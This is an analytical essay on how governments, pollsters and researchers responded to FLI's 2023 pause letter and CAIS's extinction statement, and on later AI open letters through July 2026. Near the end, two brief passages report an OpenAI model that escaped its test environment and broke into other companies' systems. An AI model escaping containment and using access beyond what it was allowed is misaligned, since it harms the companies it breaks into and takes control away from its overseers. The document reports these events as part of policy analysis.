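On 30 March 2023, a reporter told the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she replied that the administration had already addressed many of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an October 2022 set of principles for developers. She had nothing to announce, and she mentioned a "comprehensive process" at least five times. The reporter also quoted a warning, evidently Yudkowsky's, that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite pause. She referred to the process again and neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

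President Biden met his science advisers on 4 April to discuss AI. The White House said they would talk about rights, safety and national security. The meeting came soon after the letter, but there is no sign that the letter prompted it.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, also responded on 30 March. In a release reprinted in Coordinates' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it mentioned "calls by over 1000 tech workers" for a pause and urged governments to carry out its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states had adopted in 2021. The Future of Life Institute wrote approvingly that UNESCO had "leveraged our letter".

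UNESCO used the letter to support a different conclusion from FLI's. FLI wanted laboratories to stop because adequate safeguards did not exist, whereas UNESCO said its Recommendation "provides all the necessary safeguards". UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, called for "stronger ethical rules", according to Fox News' *UN agency calls on governments to implement global ethical framework for AI*, but she meant the rules her agency already had.

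In its FAQ, FLI mentioned that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to stop new GPT releases. This complaint came from a private group, so it doesn't count as a government response. The group's founder, Marc Rotenberg, had also signed the pause letter, as he explained in Fox News' *Elon Musk's call to pause AI developments 'exactly correct'*. His support for both doesn't show that either led to the other.

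The most considered reply came in April, when twelve members of the European Parliament who were writing the European Union's AI law signed *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They came from five political groups and included Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the law. They named FLI and its proposed moratorium, shared "some of the concerns", and disagreed with some of the "more alarmist statements". They agreed with the letter's "core message", which they took to be that AI needed "significant political attention", though most readers would have said it was to stop training.

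The twelve instead undertook to write rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other companies build products. They also asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit on AI, and they wanted the EU-US Trade and Technology Council to agree on the summit's agenda at its next meeting. That meeting, in Sweden, coincided with the release of the extinction statement. The pause letter thus has a better-documented connection with the council than CAIS's statement does.

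Tudorache called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal" that the issue needed serious political attention, according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls for summit on emerging tech*. The twelve cited FLI's letter but gave the technology itself as their main reason for acting, writing that the arrival of powerful AI, and the public's access to it, had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work".

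Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, rejected a pause more plainly. In *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a statement of 18 June, he said that "now is not the time to press the pause button". He was probably referring to FLI's letter, though he did not mention FLI in that passage.

One legislator, Bill Essayli of the California State Assembly, took up the call for a pause. On 4 May, he introduced *AJR 6*, a resolution urging the US government to impose an immediate moratorium. It borrows heavily from FLI's letter, including the ceiling at GPT-4 and the phrase "long AI summer". Even if it had passed, it would only have expressed the legislature's opinion. The legislature sent it to a committee a week later, and the resolution's record lists one sponsor and no votes.

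Essayli also made the demand much broader than FLI had. In *AJR 6 Urges U.S. Congress, President to Pause AI Development* (Office of Assemblyman Bill Essayli, 2023), he called on the government to "immediately pause AI development for at least 6 months", whereas FLI wanted to stop only the largest training runs. A reader who first heard of the idea from Essayli could easily have thought it absurd.

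The moratorium also came up at the Senate hearing on 16 May, where Altman and Marcus both testified. Altman repeated that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and said it had no plans to start in the next six months.

### Replies to the extinction statement

When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about CAIS's statement, she said that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. On 31 May, another reporter asked John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took the warning seriously. The reporter misnamed CAIS as the "Center for Artificial Intelligence Security" and spoke of a "dozen experts", although hundreds of people had signed the statement.

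Kirby replied that the administration had taken AI seriously "since coming into office" and pointed to a recent meeting with technology executives. According to the White House transcript, he concluded, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously." Jean-Pierre had given almost the same answer in March during the exchange about the pause letter, saying, "We are taking this very seriously."

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, reposted the extinction statement on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this," as STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The Campaign for AI Safety told its supporters that Sunak had "promised to look into AI existential risk", congratulated Krueger and CAIS, and added, "Now, let's go all the way to a moratorium!" But Sunak had promised very little, and on 31 May, Hayward (2023), in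 *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still described the British government as "keenly light touch".

Sunak's interest in the subject also predates CAIS's statement. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Their joint statement lists the risks they discussed, ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". A forum post, *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI*, quoted the latter phrase. All three executives signed CAIS's sentence, which was released six days after the meeting. Sunak may have reposted it partly because he had just heard the same warning in person.

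António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a press briefing on disinformation on 12 June that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", and that "we must take those warnings seriously", according to the official text, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He then spent most of his speech on online hatred and lies, which he said were already causing grave harm, and warned that newer forms of AI must not distract people from that harm.

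A reporter asked Guterres about the "letter signed by 350 of the top scientists" and whether the UN should bring governments together to discuss AI. He described plans for a scientific advisory board and, later in the year, a high-level advisory body on AI. He also liked the idea of an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but said only member states could create one. He did not say that CAIS's statement had inspired these plans or his support for an agency. OpenAI's leaders had proposed such an agency in May, and Guterres said the company's chief executive had recently attended a meeting of his senior managers.

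When another reporter asked for his own assessment, Guterres said his central worry was that AI might remove "human agency". He feared it could create "a monster that nobody will be able to control". He was raising loss of control, which CAIS had left out of its sentence.

In the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, delivered to the European Parliament on 13 September, she quoted the extinction statement in full and said the warning came from hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. She also promoted the EU's AI law, proposed an expert panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate change, and announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models.

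Sunak quoted the sentence again on 26 October, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology, but then listed dangers such as chemical weapons, terrorism and fraud. According to a transcript, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, he placed the loss of human control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and then quoted CAIS's warning.

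Sunak also announced that Britain would establish an AI safety institute, as The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) reported. Of the official responses, this comes closest to an action attributed to the extinction statement. But Sunak's warning also drew on his government's own analysis of AI's risks, published that day, which included an assessment by the intelligence services.

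### What each design let officials do

Most officials who answered the pause letter neither accepted nor refused its demand. Jean-Pierre, UNESCO and the twelve European legislators all responded as if FLI had merely said that AI deserved more attention, and agreed. Officials could repeat the extinction statement's claim without committing to anything, but whichever text they were answering, they usually moved on to their own plans.

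| Official response | Text | Grade | What the official put forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Pierre, March | Pause letter | Remark | The 2022 blueprint |
| UNESCO, March | Pause letter | Document | Its 2021 Recommendation |
| Twelve European legislators, April | Pause letter | Document | Foundation-model rules and a summit |
| Essayli, May | Pause letter | Document | The moratorium itself |
| Kirby, May | Extinction statement | Remark | Meetings with executives |
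| Sunak, May | Extinction statement | Remark | Nothing specific |
| Guterres, June | Extinction statement | Document | Rules for online platforms and a UN advisory body |
| Von der Leyen, September | Extinction statement | Document | The AI law, an expert panel and supercomputer access |
| Sunak, October | Extinction statement | Document | An AI safety institute |

The way CAIS designed its statement made it much easier to quote than FLI's letter. Sunak and von der Leyen could read it out without changing what they wanted to say in their speeches, whereas a prime minister who read out FLI's demand would have had to say whether he intended to stop OpenAI.

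That also makes their quotations less significant. Von der Leyen could warn of extinction and then offer start-ups the computers to train more AI without contradicting the statement. Doing so would have been very difficult if she had quoted the pause letter with approval. Sunak's government, which favoured light-touch regulation, and the Commission, which was trying to pass a comprehensive AI law, both found the statement useful, so it can't have done much to settle their disagreement.

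UN Secretary-General Guterres attributed the comparison with nuclear war to scientists and experts, but *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) presented it as his own warning. This mistake was useful to an organisation that wanted to make extinction respectable to talk about, because it turned a cautious sentence into a headline with the UN's authority behind it.

The extinction statement drew responses from more senior officials. The heads of the UN, the European Commission and the British government all cited it or repeated its comparison of AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war, while the pause letter's replies came mostly from a spokeswoman, a UN agency and legislators. The statement's wording probably helped, but so did the executives' signatures and its release two months after the letter, when AI was higher on the political agenda. Von der Leyen and Sunak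 were also speaking in the autumn, shortly before Britain hosted a summit on AI safety.

The pause letter drew the more detailed response. The twelve European legislators rejected its tone and ignored its deadline, but they set out what they would do about foundation models and what they expected from governments and companies. FLI had given them a proposal to improve on, while the extinction statement, which called only for making extinction risk a global priority, gave officials much less to correct.

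### FLI's claim of influence

In September 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* claimed that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It noted that since the letter, the EU had strengthened its draft law, Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, and the White House had convened emergency meetings. The timing is weak evidence that the letter caused these actions, because almost everything governments did in response to ChatGPT and GPT-4 came after it.

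The strongest evidence that FLI's letter influenced governments comes from Europe, where twelve legislators writing the EU's AI Act cited it when they promised rules for foundation models. The letter did not start that process, because the Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, and the legislators said that new technology had made them reconsider it. But the letter may have strengthened their case or led them to act sooner.

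FLI has less to support its claim about Washington. Jean-Pierre said on 30 March that a federal process on AI was already under way, and Kirby traced the administration's interest back to its first days in office. Politicians rarely admit that an open letter changed their minds, so these answers don't rule out some influence. The Senate hearings are also inconclusive. Senators heard from Marcus, who had signed FLI's letter, but they had an obvious reason to question the head of OpenAI once millions of people were using his product.

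It is even harder to credit the global summit to either text. The European legislators asked for a summit in April, in the document that cited FLI's letter. Sunak announced one in early June, just after the extinction statement, and Guterres said on 12 June that the UN would support it. But the legislators had wanted Biden and von der Leyen to convene it, and Sunak had already discussed international collaboration with the heads of the laboratories in May. Supporters of FLI and CAIS could each plausibly argue that their own text was decisive.

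Some influence would not show up in citations. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, later chaired the British government's taskforce on foundation models. Signing clearly did not disqualify him, but his appointment is not evidence that signing got him the job.

Signers of FLI's letter disagreed about what the six months had achieved. Russell compared humanity to an office that had answered a message from approaching aliens with an automatic reply. After the pause letter, he said, governments "returned to the office" and read the message. The political scientist Danielle Allen found it "a relief" to see officials stepping up. Marcus, however, saw "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and pointed out that no new laws had passed.

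FLI admitted that no one had paused. Aguirre complained in the six-month review that companies acknowledged the possible need to slow down but would not say when or how. He said governments needed the ability to halt development, but "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". In his retrospective a year after the letter, he conceded that companies had instead made vast investments in training ever-larger systems. It is easy to show that governments started paying attention around the time of the letter, but FLI would need more than a list of later events to show that the letter was the reason.

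### Where a pause stands in law

No law has imposed the pause FLI asked for. The closest thing in the United States is a proposed power in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, three times as long as the six-month minimum pause in FLI's letter.

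The two ideas also differ in substance. FLI wanted laboratories to stop immediately at a fixed ceiling, and wanted governments to step in only if the laboratories refused. The draft would give officials a standing power to slow development when they chose. Many people have proposed slowing AI down since 2023, so the resemblance is no reason to credit FLI's letter for the draft. Transformer also describes another bill before Congress, the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. FLI's pause would have applied earlier, during training.

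## Polls and experiments on the two messages

Pollsters asked Americans about each text within a week of its release, and majorities backed both. The results are harder to compare than they look, and none of the polls measured whether reading either text changed anyone's mind.

### What the pollsters asked

YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 US adults on 3 April. It first told them that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had signed a letter calling for a halt of at least six months to work on certain large AI systems, because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". 69% supported a pause, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

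That introduction gave only the supporters' side. In a second poll, on 7–11 April, YouGov randomly gave each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question. Support for the pause was 57% among those who saw no introduction, 61% among those who saw the original wording, and 60% among those also told that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large social and economic benefits. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but with only about 333 people per version, the poll could easily have missed a five-point difference.

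The original wording drew 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second, a larger gap than between any two of the three versions. In the second poll, YouGov surveyed only citizens and asked about the pause after its questions about human extinction. Support fell even though thinking about extinction might be expected to increase it.

Elsey and Moss (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, found less support still in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. They polled 2,444 US adults on 14 April and adjusted the results to match the national population. They told people only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and that other technology leaders disagreed. Support was 51%, with 25% against, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. Elsey and Moss attributed the lower figure to their more neutral framing. Mentioning unnamed critics had made no visible difference in YouGov's polling,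 but opponents with the same standing as the signers may be harder to dismiss. YouGov had also offered no neutral answer.

The same two researchers presented CAIS's sentence, word for word, to 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June. Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed with it (59% did, 26% did not and 12% were neutral) and whether they supported it (58% did, 22% did not and 18% were neutral).

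| Poll in 2023 | What people responded to | For | Against | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Pause, with signers mentioned | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Pause alone | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Pause, with signers mentioned | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Pause, with signers and critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | Pause, with leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% | 24% |
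| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June | Extinction statement: agree? | 59% | 26% | 15% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June | Extinction statement: support? | 58% | 22% | 20% |

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The 59 percent agreement with the extinction statement and the 51 percent support for a pause are not directly comparable. A pause requires giving something up, but agreeing that a risk should be a priority does not. The April respondents, who were asked about the pause, had also just read that some technology leaders opposed it, and Rethink Priorities mentions no such counterargument for the June poll on the statement.

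The polls also do not show whether the same people backed both messages. If 59% accept the statement and 51% want a pause, the share who do both could be anywhere from 10% to 51%. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree with the statement might not support specific policies, and that people might support such policies without thinking AI is as serious as pandemics or nuclear war.

The pollsters also asked people to support less than FLI had proposed. "Some kinds of AI development" is vaguer than a ceiling at GPT-4, and the questions didn't mention a government moratorium. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, commissioned a YouGov poll on "a legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research. According to the research group AI Impacts, 49% supported it and 25% opposed it, so legal force may not have deterred many people. AI Impacts also cautioned that other pollsters,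 including Rethink Priorities, might have agendas.

Americans were less worried about AI than about the other dangers CAIS had named. In YouGov's second poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, against 66% for nuclear weapons and 53% for a pandemic. When Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Many of the people who agreed with CAIS's sentence in June must have taken "alongside" to mean only that AI belonged on the same list.

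Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) found that 36% of those who disagreed thought other priorities mattered more, with climate change a common example. Only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war helped CAIS convey the scale of the danger, but it seems to have reduced public agreement more than the word "extinction" did.

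Much of the public had accepted a similar claim before the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its statement. On 17 May, *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of respondents thought AI could threaten humanity and 22% disagreed. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* gives the sample as 4,415 US adults, with 17% unsure, and notes that the poll left open which risks people had in mind. CAIS almost certainly used this poll when it wrote in its press release that 61% of Americans "believe AI threatens humanity's future", although respondents had said only that it could.

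Rethink Priorities estimated that 71% of adults in April, and 68% in June, worried about AI's effects only a little or not at all. The figure hardly changed even though Hinton's resignation, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement all came between the two polls.

### The objection that extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of both texts thought that warnings about extinction would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote the parrots paper, made this objection within days of the pause letter. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations",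 according to a summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They wanted regulators to address transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

After the extinction statement, Alex Hanna and Bender wrote in *Scientific American* that corporate laboratories were using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar*, Price, the philosopher who had signed both texts, quotes and answers their editorial.

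The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQ that it was "absolutely not" indifferent to present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage, among others, and cited its support for the EU's AI law and for American action against misleading claims about AI. "These are not mutually exclusive challenges," it wrote. Hendrycks similarly told O'Brien that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of current products while starting to address later risks.

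Critics claimed that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. This could happen even though people can care about both, because news space is limited. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, breaks the critics' argument into steps, one of which is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that this causes the distraction. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment, which then led to more worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, someone would still have to show that the money took attention from bias or misinformation.

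### The test by Hoes and Gilardi

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether hearing about existential risk distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

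Researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

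The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms, which should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from them, rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third. The increase in the third experiment was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

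One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, with a corrected P value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The third and largest experiment did not replicate this drop and instead estimated a rise of 0.11. The 95% confidence interval for that rise, calculated from the published P value, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. Participants in every experiment had also lived through a year of headlines about AI and extinction, so showing them five more could not reveal whether the earlier ones had already shifted their concerns.

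People can also rate two dangers highly, while a minister with limited time has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern immediately after reading. They did not measure legislators' agendas or funders' choices, where Hanna and Bender had located the problem. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats regulatory attention and funding as open questions.

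The distraction hypothesis looks weak for ordinary readers and unproven for officials, since the evidence from governments' actions is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as extreme dangers. But at the summit in Britain a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risks concerned misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and only one was about AI's effects on society. The House of Lords has since warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

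### Experiments with other AI warnings

There is less evidence on whether talk of extinction moves people to act. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether participants supported or signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their article doesn't report the results. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which were most likely to prompt that kind of action. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and respond better to dangers they can connect with their own lives.

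Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and advocacy organisations, but a bias towards extinction warnings would have produced the opposite result. Their method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message might persuade some people. They describe the extinction statement as apparently the most successful attempt so far to draw public and media attention to AI risk, but they found that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low. CAIS was mainly trying to embolden experts, so weak public mobilisation doesn't mean that it failed to achieve its main aim.

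*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports how focus groups reacted to two arguments for worrying about AI catastrophe. Participants turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened. In July 2026, Engagious told them that they should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced this argument with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. That worked much better. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people at random, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the finding is some evidence against relying on prominent names, as the extinction statement did.

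The groups also supported six specific policies, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives liked these policies better than "more regulation" in general. This suggests that FLI could have won support for its governance proposals from people who rejected its gravest warnings.

Hearing that experts agree may itself persuade people. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about expert agreement increased support for AI. It doesn't follow that such messages would also increase concern about AI.

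### A trial that would compare the two designs

No published experiment appears to have compared the pause letter and the extinction statement directly. Such an experiment would not be difficult, because FLI's opening demand and CAIS's sentence are almost the same length. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one, the other or both, and show a third of each group no signers, a third scientists and a third executives. The signers shown would need to have signed both texts, so that neither is attributed to someone who refused it. Bengio and Russell could serve as the scientists, and Mostaque and Leahy as the executives.

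A control group that read something unrelated would bring the number of groups to ten. With 1,000 people in each, the trial would be slightly smaller than the three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi combined, and could compare support for a policy after each text to within about 2.5 percentage points. Everyone would answer the same questions about extinction, bias, a pause and milder rules, so the trial would avoid comparing agreement with a claim to support for a demand. A follow-up question a month later would show whether any effect had lasted.

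Researchers could also observe what people do. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) recorded signatures on Change.org petitions in an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Recording signatures here would show whether including a demand in a message makes readers more willing to act or only gives them something to object to.

Given CAIS's purpose, a second trial should recruit AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by Russell, one of two other warnings, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. To test the idea of common knowledge directly, a similar study could ask researchers whether they would sign each text, how many of their colleagues they think are worried, and whether they would raise the subject at work.

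Neither trial could recreate a week of headlines about Musk, and few participants in either would be new to warnings about AI. Organisers would therefore learn more from the trials about how to write the next letter than about why people responded as they did in 2023.

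## Other AI open letters, from 2015 to 2026

The closest available substitute for a controlled trial is a comparison with other open letters about AI, whose organisers faced the same choices as FLI and CAIS. Two of these letters combine features of the two 2023 texts. In October 2025, FLI published a demand almost as short as CAIS's statement. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies and the head of one leading laboratory signed a demand.

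### FLI's milder texts of 2015 and 2017

In January 2015, FLI circulated a four-paragraph letter at its first conference, in Puerto Rico, and published it on 12 January with a twelve-page document on research priorities. The signers wanted more research on keeping AI safe and under control, and did not ask anyone to stop developing it. They also mentioned its benefits, such as a possible end to disease and poverty. More than 150 people signed at first, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, Musk, Russell and the founders of DeepMind.

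Tegmark was looking for common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people, including the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage of the alleged risks was giving the field a bad name. Both groups could support a call for more research, which required nothing of AI companies. A rich signer could also fund the research himself, and Musk's $10 million donation to FLI paid for research of this kind.

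In 2017, FLI drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, which it later quoted in the pause letter. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a page on a question-and-answer site, leaders of AI laboratories agreed to them, as did some researchers who doubt that AI threatens humanity's existence, including LeCun. LeCun later opposed the pause and did not sign CAIS's statement. One principle called for planning for advanced AI with suitable care, but a company could endorse it and then decide for itself what care was suitable. Six years later, FLI complained in the pause letter that nobody was doing this planning, so the wide agreement had achieved little.

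### A prohibition in thirty words

FLI released its Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development will proceed "safely and controllably". The statement is one sentence of 30 words, eight more than the extinction statement.

Unlike the pause letter's six-month pause, the prohibition has no end date, and scientists could not end it by themselves because the public would also have to agree. The wording "not lifted before" also leaves open whether meeting both conditions would be enough. But a company could keep improving its chatbots as long as they fell short of superintelligence, whereas the pause letter's limit applied to the next model.

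FLI gave its reasons in a separate paragraph, which a blog reprinted in *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). They range from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security and "even potential human extinction". The pause letter raised much the same dangers, but this time FLI kept them out of the sentence that people were endorsing.

The launch also seems to have gone better than the March 2023 launch. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is timestamped 4:01 a.m. UTC, one minute past midnight in New York, which suggests that reporters had the text early and that the embargo held. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signers that day. FLI presumably had most of those names before it opened the form to the public.

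The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures on the Superintelligence Statement later the same day, and CAIS's newsletter soon reported over 50,000. In June 2026, the institute listed 134,015 signatures, more than four times the pause letter's total. The pause letter gained nearly all its signatures within about two months, but the newer statement has kept gaining them. As in 2023, anyone could sign, so the total is weak evidence of expert opinion.

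### Who signed, and which lab leaders stayed away

The famous signers span an unusually wide political range. Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, and so did Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. FLI's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which carries a later date than the launch, also names a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and five Nobel laureates. Bannon and Rice seem unlikely to agree on the seven governance proposals in the pause letter.

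Hinton, who did not sign the 2023 pause letter, signed FLI's new text, which makes a much longer-lasting demand. Wozniak and Harari also signed it. Both had signed the pause letter but were missing from CAIS's list at the end of May 2023, so for them, at least, a demand was not an obstacle to signing.

No head of a leading AI laboratory signed FLI's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the extinction statement, when TIME described their companies as "widely seen as the three most cutting-edge AI labs". FLI gave as one of its reasons that many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence within a decade. A chief executive who signed would have been asking governments to prohibit what his company was trying to do.

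FLI released a poll of Americans alongside the statement, which gave some evidence on public buy-in. In the poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current lack of it. Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, but the remainder presumably includes people with no opinion.

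### What thirty words left unclear

In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compared the new statement with both texts from 2023. CAIS wrote that it had meant its own statement to establish a consensus about AI's risks, while FLI's pause letter had demanded a specific policy "on a clear time frame". It thought the new statement created a powerful consensus about the risks "while also calling for action". This assessment is generous, because the new statement lacks the time frame that CAIS singled out in the pause letter, and its signatories do not include the executives who had made CAIS's own statement front-page news.

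FLI's supporters did not agree on what they had demanded either. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, but Tegmark said in the same press release that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. News reports differed too. Bloomberg wrote of a ban, while AFP wrote that the signers wanted an end to the development of AI that can outsmart people. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported a call to suspend work on artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that can do many tasks better than humans, a description that arguably fit systems companies were already selling.

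FLI also defines superintelligence in two different ways. In its paragraph of reasons, superintelligence can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but in the press release it only has to outperform them at "most cognitive tasks". A machine that beat everyone at two-thirds of such tasks would meet the second definition but not the first. In 2023, FLI caused similar confusion by switching between "more powerful" and "larger" than GPT-4.

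The policy analyst Dean Ball and others complained on the social network X that the signers had not explained how to carry out a moratorium, which would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus motivates people to work out the details. Both sides have a point. In 2023, FLI told laboratories and then governments to act, and critics attacked the plan. In 2025, FLI did not specify who should act, which gave critics less to attack, but a sympathetic minister would not know what to do first.

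Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the 2023 call for a pause. It did not heed the new petition either. Nine months later, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research.

### The staff letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of about 160 words released on 28 July 2026, warns that AI may soon improve faster than people can understand or control it, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that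 its AI models had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems.

The employees asked only for means of verification that would make it possible to slow down later, so their request doesn't require anyone to slow down now. FLI's pause would have needed such means in 2023, when they hardly existed.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording before endorsing it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's endorsement is therefore poor evidence that a demand written by outsiders can persuade a laboratory.

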